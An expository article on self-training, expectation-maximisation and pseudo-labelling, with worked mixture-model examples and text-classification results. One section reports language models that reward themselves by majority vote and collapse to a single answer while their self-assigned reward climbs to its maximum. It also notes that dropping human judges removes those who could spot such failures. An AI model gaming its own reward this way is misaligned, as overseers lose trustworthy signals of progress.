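# Self-training from unlabelled data and drift in self-generated targets

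## What it means for a model to learn from its own guesses

Self-training fits a machine-learning model to unlabelled data. The model guesses the missing labels, a training algorithm refits the model to those guesses, and the cycle repeats. Engineers have used versions of it since the 1960s, mostly because raw data is easy to collect and labelling it takes time. Since about 2022, researchers have also applied it to large language models, on questions whose right answers are unknown or hard to get. Self-training can produce a good classifier from a few labels, but it can also make a model confident in wrong answers, and the metrics reported during training may look good in either case.

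Suppose a network administrator wants a program that picks out urgent e-mails. She has labelled ten messages, five urgent and five ordinary, and has ten thousand more in an archive. The ten are labelled data because each pairs an input (the text) with a label. The ten thousand are unlabelled data, which consist of inputs alone. A statistician would call each missing label a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the model includes but nobody has observed. A gold label is one that people take as the ground truth. A target is the value that training pushes the model to output for an example, whatever its source. The target is the gold label for the ten labelled messages, but the model itself will supply the targets for the other ten thousand.

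Suppose the classifier works by counting words. "Server" occurs in three of the urgent messages and in none of the ordinary ones, while "outage" occurs in none of the ten. After training on the ten, the classifier treats "server" as a sign of urgency and gives "outage" no weight. When it labels the archive, many of the messages it marks as urgent mention a server, and a good share of those also mention an outage. After refitting on the enlarged set, it learns from its own labels that "outage" is also evidence of urgency, even in messages that never mention a server. In the same way, a vendor's newsletters about server discounts could lead it to wrongly treat "discount" as a sign of urgency.

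### The loop

The procedure has four steps.

1. Start: fit a first model, usually on the gold labels, or take one from somewhere else.
2. Guess targets: run the current model on the unlabelled inputs and record a target for each.
3. Refit: train a model on those targets, usually together with the gold labels.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the targets stop changing or somebody stops the run.

The teacher is the model that produces the targets in step 2, and the student is the model trained on them in step 3. They may be two versions of one model, in which case this round's student becomes the next round's teacher.

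Most methods in this family keep the skeleton and alter one or two of the steps.

| Method | Step | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation-maximisation (EM) | 2 | The target is a probability for each class |
| Inferring labels from unreliable labellers | 1, 2 | People's conflicting votes start the loop, and each guess weighs labellers by their estimated reliability |
| Pseudo-labelling | 2 | The target is the single likeliest class, often only where confidence is high |
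| Retraining on generated data | 2 | The model produces the inputs as well as the targets |
| Majority-vote training of language models | 2, 3 | The commonest of several sampled answers becomes the target, and reinforcement learning replaces ordinary fitting |
| Label-free elicitation from language models | 1, 2 | Pretraining stands in for gold labels, and the guesses have to fit together |
| Reward modelling with few labels | 2 | The target is a preference between two outputs |
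| Drift checks | 4 | A few gold labels decide whether the loop goes on |

*The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) explains that predicted labels are called pseudo-labels because they are only "pseudo-correct" compared with the true ones. The usual precaution against wrong labels is a threshold. In *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe a version in which only examples that clear a set margin get a pseudo-label and join the training set.

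The loop fits around almost any supervised method, which makes it convenient but hard to reason about. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) complain in *Semi-Supervised Learning* that its effect depends on the method inside it. If step 3 only minimises training errors, the unlabelled data have no effect, because the first model already agrees with every label it assigned. If step 3 looks for the boundary with the widest margin, the boundary moves away from the unlabelled points. In other cases, they say, it seems unclear what self-training is doing.

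### Where the information comes from

A model's guesses contain only information that was already in the model or in the inputs. Anything new the model learns must therefore come from structure in the inputs, such as which words occur together and which messages resemble each other.

Let x be an input and y its label. Unlabelled data are a sample from p(x), the distribution of inputs, but a classifier needs p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Chapelle and colleagues note that unlabelled data can help only if knowing p(x) is useful for inferring p(y|x). The most common way to meet this condition is to assume that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Chapelle and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. People rarely write the very elongated zero that would fall halfway between a 0 and a 1, so that empty region is a reasonable place to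 draw the boundary between the two classes.

The limits of this show up in one line of algebra. The likelihood is the probability that a model with given parameters assigns to the observed data. For a single unlabelled e-mail in a two-class model it is

p(x) = p(urgent) · p(x | urgent) + p(ordinary) · p(x | ordinary).

Swapping the two class names throughout leaves the sum unchanged, so no amount of unlabelled mail can settle which of two clusters is the urgent one. The clusters also might not reflect urgency at all. The archive might divide more cleanly by language, or into mail from people and mail from machines, and likelihood is highest for whichever division best accounts for the words. Something outside the unlabelled data has to identify urgency as the division that matters, and in the example the ten gold labels do this.

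Unlabelled data can improve accuracy considerably when labels are few. Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell, in their chapter of the volume by Chapelle and colleagues, used EM with 10,000 unlabelled articles to sort Usenet articles into twenty newsgroups. With one labelled article per group, adding the unlabelled articles raised accuracy from 20% to 35%. With 300 labels in all, accuracy rose from 52% to 66%, and with 5,500 it rose only from 76% to 78%.

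Another of their experiments shows that a model can find useful clusters in unlabelled data but assign some of them to the wrong class. On five easily confused computing newsgroups, with ten labelled articles and 3,000 unlabelled ones, ordinary EM reached 58% accuracy. A slower search called deterministic annealing found parameters with higher likelihood but scored only 51%, because it matched some clusters to the wrong newsgroup. With the clusters matched perfectly, the same solution scored 67%, a gain of sixteen percentage points from very little outside information. The researchers point out that anyone with a little knowledge of computers could do the matching from each cluster's ten most indicative words.

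### From pattern detectors to language models

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that detects an unknown signal in noise. With a teacher, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder showed that a version "using its own output instead of a teacher" does not converge to that detector, though in any practical case it performs almost as well. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, described the probabilistic form of this loop in general terms and showed that a round of EM never lowers the likelihood. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used the loop to distinguish word senses. For 7,538 occurrences of "plant", he chose two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", which together labelled about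 2% of the examples. Each round added the examples that the classifier could label with enough confidence and dropped any whose confidence had since fallen. The final accuracy was 97.1%, against 97.7% for a fully supervised version. Yarowsky described such seeds as an "anchor and guide". Work on language models began around 2022 and has grown fast since. The self-reward methods tabulated in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) all date from 2025.

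Those methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's outputs receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring outputs more probable. When the rewards are verifiable, a program computes them by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model for a prompt. Training typically draws several rollouts per prompt and scores them relative to each other.

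Many training set-ups also subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one that training began with. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

summed over all outcomes x. It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and grows as P puts weight where Q puts little. If P gives two answers 90% and 10% while Q gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Exchange P and Q and it is about 0.51, so the order matters. The penalty restrains movement in every direction alike. It holds no information about whether a given move was towards the truth.

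Checkable rewards need something to check against, but *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) notes that ground-truth labels are hard or costly to obtain in many practical settings. According to He and colleagues, reliable ground truth becomes steadily less feasible to collect once models match or pass human experts in a specialised field. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point to tasks with several valid outcomes, such as creative writing, and to chains of reasoning so long that checking them is expensive. Near the limit of expert ability, human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors.

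Letting a model supply its own rewards is the obvious response to a shortage of human judgements, but the people who could provide those judgements are also the ones who could notice the training going wrong. Without them, a developer can see the reward rising but has little other evidence of whether the model is improving.

### Failures that share the name drift

Drift means that a model's self-generated targets become less accurate over training while the training objective still improves. People use the word for failures with quite different causes, and a fix for one can make another worse.

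Sometimes the cause is a bad starting point. The likelihood usually has several local maxima, and a method that only moves uphill stops at whichever one it reaches from where it began. The gap between 58% and 67% in the newsgroup experiment is a failure of this kind, since a better solution existed for the same model and articles. Yarowsky's results include a starker case, the word "sake" (benefit or drink). With two seed words, his algorithm reached 59.6% accuracy, well below the 82.8% from always choosing the more common sense. With seeds from dictionary definitions, it reached 95.8%. He reports that pairs of seed words do worst when a single word cannot represent the range of a sense. Better seeds or a more thorough search can fix this kind of failure.

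A misspecified model, meaning one that cannot reproduce the process that generated the data under any parameter setting, does harm even when the search is perfect. Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell explain this with the administrator's inbox. Ordinary mail includes personal notes, routine requests, spam and more, so a model that allows it only one characteristic pattern of words cannot represent it well. Such a model can gain likelihood by assigning some of the ordinary mail to the "urgent" class. The researchers measured the effect on Reuters news stories. When the task was to identify stories about corporate acquisitions, adding 7,000 unlabelled articles lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 81.3%, and across their runs the more probable models were almost always less accurate. More searching makes this problem worse, and more unlabelled data may too. The remedy is to change the model, and accuracy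 rose to 91.1% when they gave the other stories several word patterns instead of one and used the labelled examples to choose how many.

Errors can also accumulate because the targets change. EM revises its guesses every round too, but they serve a fixed objective, the likelihood of the observed data. Self-training with hard labels has no such fixed reference. Once the discount newsletters enter the training set as urgent, the next classifier learns from them, labels more messages like them as urgent and adds those as well. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (2015) describes how reinforcing an early mistake in this way can move the solution away from the optimum. Yarowsky had already seen this in practice. His algorithm could usually undo a wrong label, but certain strong cues became entrenched for the wrong sense, so he periodically widened the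 context window and randomly perturbed the confidence threshold to dislodge them.

In language models the dependence is tighter, because the model being trained also sets the reward. Under a majority vote, a rollout earns the reward by agreeing with the other rollouts, so more of them earn it as they converge on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. Ding (2026) reports in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that reasoning improves at first, but later accuracy drops while the reward the model assigns itself climbs to its maximum of one. In many runs, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding and colleagues found this rise and fall in every method they tested that draws rewards from the model itself, though the timing differed. The exception was small training sets, on which models avoided collapse even when all of their initial majority answers were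 wrong.

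## How expectation-maximisation fits a model to unlabelled data

Expectation-maximisation (EM) runs the self-training loop with probabilities as its targets. In each round, the E-step (for "expectation") estimates the probability that each unlabelled point belongs to each class, and the M-step (for "maximisation") refits the model to those probabilities. The likelihood of the observed data provably never falls from one round to the next. In experiments on text, a higher likelihood has sometimes meant better labels and sometimes not.

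### Two clusters on a line

Suppose a scientist has four measurements, −2, −1, 1 and 3. She believes that each was equally likely to come from either of two groups, and that the measurements within a group follow a bell curve with variance 1. One curve is centred at an unknown number θ and the other at −θ. Statisticians write this model as an equal mixture of N(θ,1) and N(−θ,1). The latent variable is the group that each measurement came from. The mirror-image centres are less restrictive than they look, because subtracting the overall mean brings any two centres into this form (Klusowski and Brinda, 2016, *Statistical Guarantees for Estimating the Centers of a Two-Component Gaussian Mixture*).

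If the scientist knew the groups, she could flip the sign of every measurement from the −θ group and average all four to estimate θ. If she knew θ, she could calculate which group each measurement probably came from. She knows neither, so she starts from a guess at θ and alternates between the two calculations.

The E-step applies Bayes' rule. Under the current θ, the probability that x came from N(θ,1) is

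w(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2θx)).

This is the responsibility of the θ group for x. With a starting guess of θ = 0.5, the responsibilities for −2, −1, 1 and 3 are 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95.

The M-step takes the average after flipping signs. Since the scientist does not know which signs to flip, each x enters twice, unflipped with weight w(x) and flipped with weight 1 − w(x). Its contribution is therefore (2w(x) − 1)·x. The factor 2w(x) − 1 equals tanh(θx), the hyperbolic tangent, which always lies between −1 and 1. One full round of EM is then

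θ′ = average of x · tanh(θx).

From 0.5, the four contributions are 1.52, 0.46, 0.46 and 2.72, and their average is 1.29. The next round gives 1.67.

| Round | θ | Responsibility of the θ group for the point 1 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.73 | −10.146 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.93 | −8.093 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.97 | −7.765 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 0.97 | −7.761 |
| Limit | 1.72 | 0.97 | −7.761 |

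The model now assigns the point 1 to a cluster with much higher confidence, although it received no new information about that point. The extra confidence comes entirely from the revised estimates of the centres. If the variance is also unknown, the M-step can re-estimate it from the same responsibilities, as in *Sharp Analysis of Expectation-Maximization for Weakly Identifiable Models* (2019).

### Why the likelihood never falls

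Let z stand for the unknown group. The log-likelihood of one measurement is

log p(x|θ) = log Σ p(x, z|θ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. The sum inside the logarithm makes this hard to maximise directly. EM gets round the problem by maximising a simpler quantity that can never exceed the log-likelihood.

Take any set of probabilities q(z) over the groups, then multiply and divide each term by q(z):

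log p(x|θ) = log Σ q(z) · [p(x, z|θ) / q(z)] ≥ Σ q(z) · log [p(x, z|θ) / q(z)].

The inequality is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. For example, the average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose natural log is 1.61, while the natural logs of 1 and 9 average 1.10.

Let B(q, θ) be the right-hand side summed over all the data, and ℓ(θ) the log-likelihood of all the data. The difference ℓ(θ) − B(q, θ) is the KL divergence from q(z) to the true responsibilities p(z|x, θ), summed over the measurements. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The M-step uses the first property, and the E-step uses the second.

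1. E-step: hold θ at its current value θₜ and set q to the responsibilities under θₜ. The gap closes, so B(qₜ, θₜ) = ℓ(θₜ).
2. M-step: hold q at qₜ and choose the θₜ₊₁ that makes B as large as possible. Since q is fixed, this amounts to fitting the model as if the fractional labels were real ones.

Together they give

ℓ(θₜ₊₁) ≥ B(qₜ, θₜ₊₁) ≥ B(qₜ, θₜ) = ℓ(θₜ).

The first inequality holds because B is a lower bound on the log-likelihood everywhere, and the second holds because the M-step maximised B. Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2016), in *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, likewise argue that maximising a lower bound that equals the log-likelihood at the current parameters never decreases the log-likelihood.

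In the first round of the example, the bound and the log-likelihood are both −10.15 at θ = 0.5. Moving to θ = 1.29 raises the bound to −8.90 and the log-likelihood to −8.09. The difference of 0.80 is the KL divergence between the old responsibilities, which the M-step used, and the ones that the new θ implies. The next E-step makes the bound and the log-likelihood equal again. The argument also holds if the M-step raises B without maximising it, which is useful for models too complicated to refit exactly.

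### Where the climb can stop

EM never lowers the likelihood from one iteration to the next, but it may not find the maximum. *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* (Wu, 1983) showed that, under conditions that many practical models satisfy, EM's estimates can converge only to stationary points of the likelihood, where its slope is zero. Such a point may be the highest peak, a lower peak or not a peak at all. Wu's stronger guarantee, that EM reaches the maximum-likelihood estimate, requires a likelihood with a single peak.

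The likelihood in the example has two peaks with a dip between them. If the scientist starts at θ = 0, both groups have the same centre, so every responsibility is one half and every tanh(θx) is zero. The new estimate is again 0, so EM stays there, even though the log-likelihood of −11.18 is the lowest point between the peaks. Any small change to the starting value avoids this. For example, a start at 0.01 gives a new estimate of about 0.037, and the estimate keeps growing from there.

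Starting at −0.5 gives −1.29 and then −1.67. These are the values from the first run with the opposite sign, and their likelihoods are exactly the same because changing the sign of θ only swaps the names of the two groups. As with the two classes of e-mail, no amount of unlabelled data can determine which group is which.

Even the best-fitting θ can be misleading, because the data may not come from two groups. Among values of θ above zero, 1.72 fits the four measurements best, with a log-likelihood of −7.76. But a flat distribution between −2 and 3, with no groups, fits them better, with a log-likelihood of −6.44. Four points are far too few to choose between the two models, particularly as the ends of the flat distribution were taken from the data. EM fits two groups regardless, because it searches only over θ.

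### Soft and hard guesses

The scientist could instead assign each measurement outright to its likelier group. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2013) calls this hard assignment, in contrast to EM's soft, or fractional, assignment. The k-means clustering algorithm uses hard assignment. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Hard EM is the same procedure with any family of probability models in place of centres.

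In the example, hard assignment replaces tanh(θx) with its sign, +1 or −1. From any positive start, the new estimate is the average of 2, 1, 1 and 3, which is 1.75, and a second round leaves it unchanged. This is self-training with pseudo-labels, in which each measurement's target is its more likely group. Soft EM never assigns a point entirely to one group. Even at the end, it gives the −θ group a 3% responsibility for the point 1.

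The gap between 1.75 and 1.72 is small, but the methods would still differ with more data. Suppose the scientist had unlimited measurements from the model with θ = 1, where the two curves overlap heavily. Soft EM would converge to 1 from any positive start, as Daskalakis and colleagues prove, but hard EM would settle at about 1.17. About 16% of the measurements from the right-hand group fall below zero, and hard assignment gives them all to the left-hand group. Each group loses its own tail across the boundary and gains the other's, which pushes the two centres apart. Kearns and colleagues argue that this is general, and that k-means tends to find clusters with less overlap than EM does.

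They identify a second bias by splitting up the loss that hard assignment minimises. Let Q₀ and Q₁ be the distributions of the points assigned to each cluster, P₀ and P₁ the models of those clusters, and w₀ and w₁ the shares of points they receive. The expected loss is

w₀ · KL(Q₀‖P₀) + w₁ · KL(Q₁‖P₁) + H(Q) − H(w₀).

The first two terms measure how badly each model fits its own points. H(Q) is the entropy (the uncertainty) of the whole data set, which does not change. H(w₀) is the entropy of the split, which is largest when half the points go to each cluster, so a more even split lowers the loss. If an administrator's urgent messages are rare, an even split would put too much mail in the urgent class. Kearns and colleagues find that soft EM does not favour even splits in this way, and show that a version of k-means with unequal cluster weights essentially removes the preference.

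Each round of hard EM lowers a fixed loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds only if every round relabels all the points and refits the same probabilistic model, so it does not apply to a loop that adds its most confident examples in batches.

Soft EM becomes more like hard EM as the model's probabilities approach 0 or 1. Kearns and colleagues note that EM becomes k-means as the variance of the bell curves shrinks to zero, because every responsibility then goes to 0 or 1. Soft EM will therefore behave much like hard EM if the model's probabilities are badly overconfident, however much the classes truly overlap.

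### Adding labelled examples

Gold labels enter in the E-step, where a labelled point keeps a responsibility of 1 for its known class and 0 for the others in every round. The M-step treats it like any other point. The same proof still holds, with the likelihood now including the known labels.

Suppose the scientist learns that the measurement 3 came from group A, and she lets θ stand for the centre of A. That measurement now contributes 3 in every round, whatever the current θ. A start at 0 moves to 0.75 in the first round, and a start at −0.5 moves to 0.14 and then 0.95. Every start now leads to 1.72, so one label has removed both the stuck point and the mirror image.

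A single label among four points has a lot of influence. But if she had a thousand copies of each measurement and still only one label, EM started from −0.5 would go to −1.72 as before, because one point hardly affects an average over 4,000. She would do better to fit the model to the labelled point alone, which gives θ = 3, and start EM from there. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (1999) start their classifiers this way in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*. They remark that when unlabelled documents vastly outnumber labelled ones, the labels significantly affect only where EM starts and which class name each cluster gets.

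If the model is right, the classifier needs few labels. Nigam and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Castelli and Cover that, once unlimited unlabelled data have determined the two bell curves, the classifier approaches the best possible one exponentially fast as labels are added. They also stress that the result assumes the data came from the model, which is almost certainly untrue of text.

### Experiments on text

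The text model is naive Bayes, which ignores word order. It treats a document as the result of rolling one die to choose the class, then rolling that class's die once to choose each word. People do not write this way, but the classifier works well when there are many labelled documents.

Training it consists mostly of counting, which makes the M-step easy to follow. If an archived e-mail has a responsibility of 0.8 for "urgent" and contains "outage" twice, it adds 1.6 to the urgent count for "outage" and 0.4 to the ordinary count. The estimated probability of a word in a class is

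(1 + weighted count of the word in the class) / (vocabulary size + weighted count of all words in the class).

The extra 1 stops a word that has not yet appeared from getting a probability of zero.

In one run on WebKB, a collection of web pages from university computer science departments, training on unlabelled pages changed which words the model associated with course pages. The task was to classify pages as student, faculty, course or project pages, starting with one labelled page per class. The labelled course page was apparently for an artificial intelligence course at Dartmouth, and the words most predictive of a course page at first included "intelligence", "artificial" and "dartmouth". After two rounds of expectation-maximisation with 2,500 unlabelled pages, they included "lecture", "homework", "assignment", "due" and "exam". Accuracy in that run rose from 50% to 71%.

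The table gives test accuracy for naive Bayes trained on the labelled documents alone and for basic EM with the unlabelled documents added. In the Reuters tasks, the classifier decides whether a news story belongs to a given topic.

| Task | Gold labels | Unlabelled documents | Labels only | With EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 10,000 | 20% | 35% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 40 | 10,000 | 27% | 43% |
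| 20 Newsgroups | 300 | 10,000 | 52% | 66% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5,500 | 10,000 | 76% | 78% |
| WebKB | 4 | 2,500 | 40% | 55% |
| WebKB | 240 | 2,500 | 81% | 79% |
| Reuters, acquisitions | 50 | 7,000 | 86.9% | 81.3% |
| Reuters, interest rates | 50 | 7,000 | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| Reuters, wheat | 50 | 7,000 | 94.0% | 94.5% |

EM helped most on the Newsgroups data. The test articles were the most recent fifth from each group, so the classifier had to label later posts after training on earlier ones, as it would in use. Reaching 70% accuracy took 2,000 labels without EM and 600 with it. But adding a small number of unlabelled articles to a small labelled set lowered accuracy. Nigam and colleagues suspect that this happened because naive Bayes is overconfident. It counts every word as independent evidence, so its class probabilities, which serve as the first fractional labels, come out close to 0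 or 1. The problem went away with many more unlabelled articles.

On WebKB, EM improved the classifier when there were few labels but made it worse when there were many. Nigam and colleagues attribute the decline to a poor match between the four classes and the clusters that best explain the pages. With 240 labels, unlabelled pages still made up 91% of the data used to estimate the parameters, so EM moved a fairly good classifier towards the clusters that best fit those pages.

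Their first remedy was to multiply the counts from unlabelled documents by a factor λ between 0 and 1. A λ of 0 ignores the unlabelled documents, and a λ of 1 gives ordinary EM. They chose λ by cross-validation, testing the classifier on each labelled page with that page's counts left out. At 240 labels, the chosen λ cut the unlabelled pages' share of the weight from 91% to 5%, so each one counted for about a two-hundredth of a labelled page. This prevented the harm from basic EM, and accuracy rose to 82%. That was significantly better than basic EM on two of the four universities they tested, but not significantly better than the 81% from ignoring the unlabelled pages. The best λ was higher when there were fewer labels, but cross-validation then had few pages to find it with.

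The Reuters stories were harder for basic EM, which lowered accuracy on seven of the ten tasks. Each task had ten labelled stories on its topic and forty on anything else. Accuracy understates the damage, because most stories are off-topic and a classifier can score well by rejecting nearly everything. The 1999 paper also reports a breakeven point, the score at which the share of flagged stories that are on topic equals the share of on-topic stories that are flagged. For stories about shipping, EM lowered accuracy only from 94.9% to 94.1%, but the breakeven point fell from 44.3% to 34.1%.

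*Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, a later analysis by Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell, compared the probability of each fitted model with its accuracy. On 20 Newsgroups the correlation was 0.98, so a more probable model was generally a better classifier. On the Reuters acquisitions task the correlation was −0.99. The most probable model there put most of the acquisition stories in one cluster with an even larger number of unrelated stories.

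Nigam and colleagues' second remedy was to give the off-topic class several clusters. With ten clusters, the correlation on the acquisitions task became 0.55. When they used the best number of clusters for each trial, EM beat plain naive Bayes on all ten tasks, and accuracy on acquisitions reached 93.1%. But finding the best number requires test labels that a practitioner would not have. When they chose the number by cross-validation on the fifty labelled stories, they usually got too few clusters, and EM beat naive Bayes on six tasks and lost on four.

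## When expectation-maximisation settles on the wrong answer

EM may settle on a wrong answer because of a bad starting point or a misspecified model. A researcher with plenty of gold labels can tell which by fitting the model to those labels and starting EM from there. If EM stays close to that fit, the earlier failure came from the starting point. If EM moves away and loses accuracy while the likelihood rises, the model is misspecified.

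### How close a start has to be

Under Wu's theorem, EM can stop at any stationary point, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing where to start. Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, worked out how close the starting point has to be to the true parameters for EM to reach them, and how fast it does so.

They begin with unlimited data, which removes the luck of the sample. Let θ* be the true parameters and M(θ) the result of one EM round that starts from θ. A round that starts at θ* also ends there, because the responsibilities are correct and refitting to them reproduces the same parameters. Balakrishnan and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a round that starts near θ* ends nearer:

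|M(θ) − θ*| ≤ κ · |θ − θ*|, with κ below 1.

Such an update is a contraction. Each round leaves at most a fraction κ of the error, so at most κᵗ of the original error remains after t rounds. The basin of attraction of θ* is the set of starting points from which EM converges to θ*, and the argument shows that it contains a ball around θ*.

The proof compares EM's actual M-step with the M-step it would perform given the correct responsibilities. This ideal M-step maximises a function q, which peaks at θ*. The proof requires two conditions.

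1. The function q is sharply peaked: at any distance from θ*, its slope is at least c times that distance.
2. The responsibilities do not depend too strongly on the parameters: at the point where the M-step lands, using the responsibilities of θ instead of those of θ* changes the slope by at most s · |θ − θ*|.

The actual M-step ends where the function it maximises has zero slope. By the second condition, the slope of q at that point is at most s · |θ − θ*|. By the first condition, a point where q has a slope this small lies within (s/c) · |θ − θ*| of the peak. So κ is s/c, and EM contracts whenever s is smaller than c. Wrong parameters still produce wrong targets, which lead to wrong parameters in the next iteration, but the error dies out because each iteration multiplies it by at most κ.

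With a finite sample, every round also adds some sampling error. Suppose that the real update differs from M by at most ε anywhere in the ball. The error after one round is then at most κ times the old error plus ε, and after t rounds it is at most

κᵗ · (starting error) + ε / (1 − κ).

If κ is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and the starting error is 0.4, the bound falls to 0.21, then 0.115, and levels off at 0.02. The sample must also be large enough that ε is at most (1 − κ) times the ball's radius, since otherwise a round could move the estimate outside the ball.

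For the mixture of N(θ*, σ²) and N(−θ*, σ²) from the previous section, now with d coordinates and n data points, the last term shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). No estimator can improve on that rate, so further rounds gain nothing once the first term is smaller than the last. Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated this with ten coordinates and 1,000 points. The distance to the true centre fell geometrically and then stopped falling, while the distance to EM's own final estimate kept shrinking to the limit of the computer's precision. An estimate that has converged to many decimal places may therefore still be some way from the true centre.

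The guarantee for this mixture requires the ratio |θ*|/σ to exceed some constant, which the theorem does not specify, and the starting point to lie within |θ*|/4 of θ*. The two centres are 2|θ*| apart, so the permitted starting error is an eighth of the distance between them. For a mixture of two regression lines with opposite slopes, the proven radius is only |θ*|/32. The true basins may be much larger than these proven radii.

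### What overlap does to speed and accuracy

The condition on |θ*|/σ reflects a real difficulty. When two groups overlap heavily, the responsibilities stay near one half, and a single measurement carries little information about which group it came from, however long the algorithm runs.

The one-dimensional example with variance 1 allows exact figures. Its EM update is the average of x · tanh(θx). Close to the answer, κ is the slope of that update at θ*:

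κ = average of x² · (1 − tanh²(θ*x)).

The same quantity, κ, determines how much an unlabelled measurement contributes. The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, called the information, measures how precisely the data fix θ. A measurement whose group is known contributes 1 to the information, and differentiating the log-likelihood twice shows that an unlabelled one contributes 1 − κ on average. Removing the label therefore loses a fraction κ of the information, which is the same as the fraction of the error that remains after each round.

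| True θ* | Error left after each round | Rounds to cut the error a thousandfold | Labelled measurements that one unlabelled measurement is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 27% | 6 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 17 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 89% | 59 | 0.11 |

When θ* is 2, the groups are four standard deviations apart and labels hardly help to locate the centres. When θ* is 0.25, the scientist needs nine unlabelled measurements to match one labelled one. Many programs stop when the parameters barely change between rounds, which can be too early. If 89% of the error remains after a round, that remaining error is eight times as large as the last step.

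Balakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier work by Redner and Walker, which found that when mixture components are poorly separated, the maximum-likelihood estimate has large variance and EM converges slowly. They also give a case where a stronger signal makes estimation harder. For linear regression with some inputs missing at random, their guarantee holds only if the coefficients are not too large relative to the noise. Larger coefficients make more of the outcome depend on the missing inputs.

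### Two components, then three

With two components, the starting point matters much less than the local theory suggests. In *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016) showed where EM ends up from every possible start, assuming unlimited data and two equally common groups with the same known covariance. If the initial θ makes an acute angle with θ*, EM converges to θ*. If the angle is obtuse, EM converges to −θ*, which is the same answer with the group names swapped. EM fails only if the angle is exactly a right angle, in which case it converges to zero and the two groups merge. In one dimension, the only such start is zero itself, where the scientist with four measurements got stuck.

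The result also holds when the two centres must be estimated separately, and it requires no minimum separation between them. A start drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in the bad set. Xu and colleagues also prove that, from any good start, the point where ordinary EM ends up converges to the true parameters as the sample grows. They caution that real samples may be too small for this limit to apply, so users still need sensible starts. Their theorem doesn't rule out the slow convergence in the table above, because a contraction factor can be below 1 but very close to it.

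Srebro had conjectured that, with unlimited data, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global one for any number of equally common, spherical Gaussian groups. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) disproved this in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* for every number of groups from three upwards.

The counterexample has two true centres fairly close together and a third far away, say at −5, 5 and 1,000, each with variance 1. If EM has one estimated centre at 0 and the other two at 1,000, the first has to cover both nearby groups while the other two share the distant one. The log-likelihood is then about 8.1 per measurement lower than the true solution's, and the gap grows without limit as the near pair moves further apart.

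EM cannot repair this, because the surplus centre at 1,000 has practically no responsibility for a measurement near 5, so the M-step leaves it where it is. To reach the better solution, the centre would have to cross the empty stretch between the groups, where it would account for no measurements. In the limit of a very distant third group, the crossing lowers the log-likelihood by only (log 2)/3, or about 0.23, per measurement. But an EM step never lowers the likelihood, so EM cannot reach the better solution and its gain of 8.1.

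Random starts do not always avoid such traps. A standard method picks as many data points at random as there are components and uses them as the initial centres. Jin and colleagues prove that for every number of components M ≥ 3, there is a well-separated mixture on which this method fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), where c is a fixed positive constant. In their mixture, half the centres lie far to the left and half far to the right, each half splits again into two well-separated quarters, and so on down to pairs.

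If both halves receive at least one initial centre, the number in each half never changes. A start can then succeed only if the halves receive equal numbers, and the same must happen again inside each half. The argument doesn't rule out a start with every centre in one half, but this is very unlikely with many centres. From the binomial probabilities, the chance of a workable start is at most 7.6% with eight components, 0.12% with sixteen, and about one in five million with thirty-two. Repeated restarts are therefore a reasonable remedy with eight components but impractical with thirty-two.

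Jin and colleagues built the mixture to defeat random starts, so it is a worst case, and many real data sets will be easier. But the three-centre trap needs only two groups that are closer to each other than to the rest, which is fairly common. Jin and colleagues also studied a variant of EM that takes small gradient steps, and proved that with random starts it almost never converges to a strict saddle point, a stationary point with an uphill direction out of it. This suggests that the failures come from true local maxima, where small random nudges would not help.

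Segol and Nadler (2021), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Learning Gaussian Mixture Models by EM and Gradient EM*, prove that EM with many components still works when each initial centre is off by almost half the distance to the nearest other true centre. They assume known weights and a separation between centres that grows slowly with the number of components. This tolerance is about as large as it could be, because a centre that is off by more than half the distance may be closer to the wrong group.

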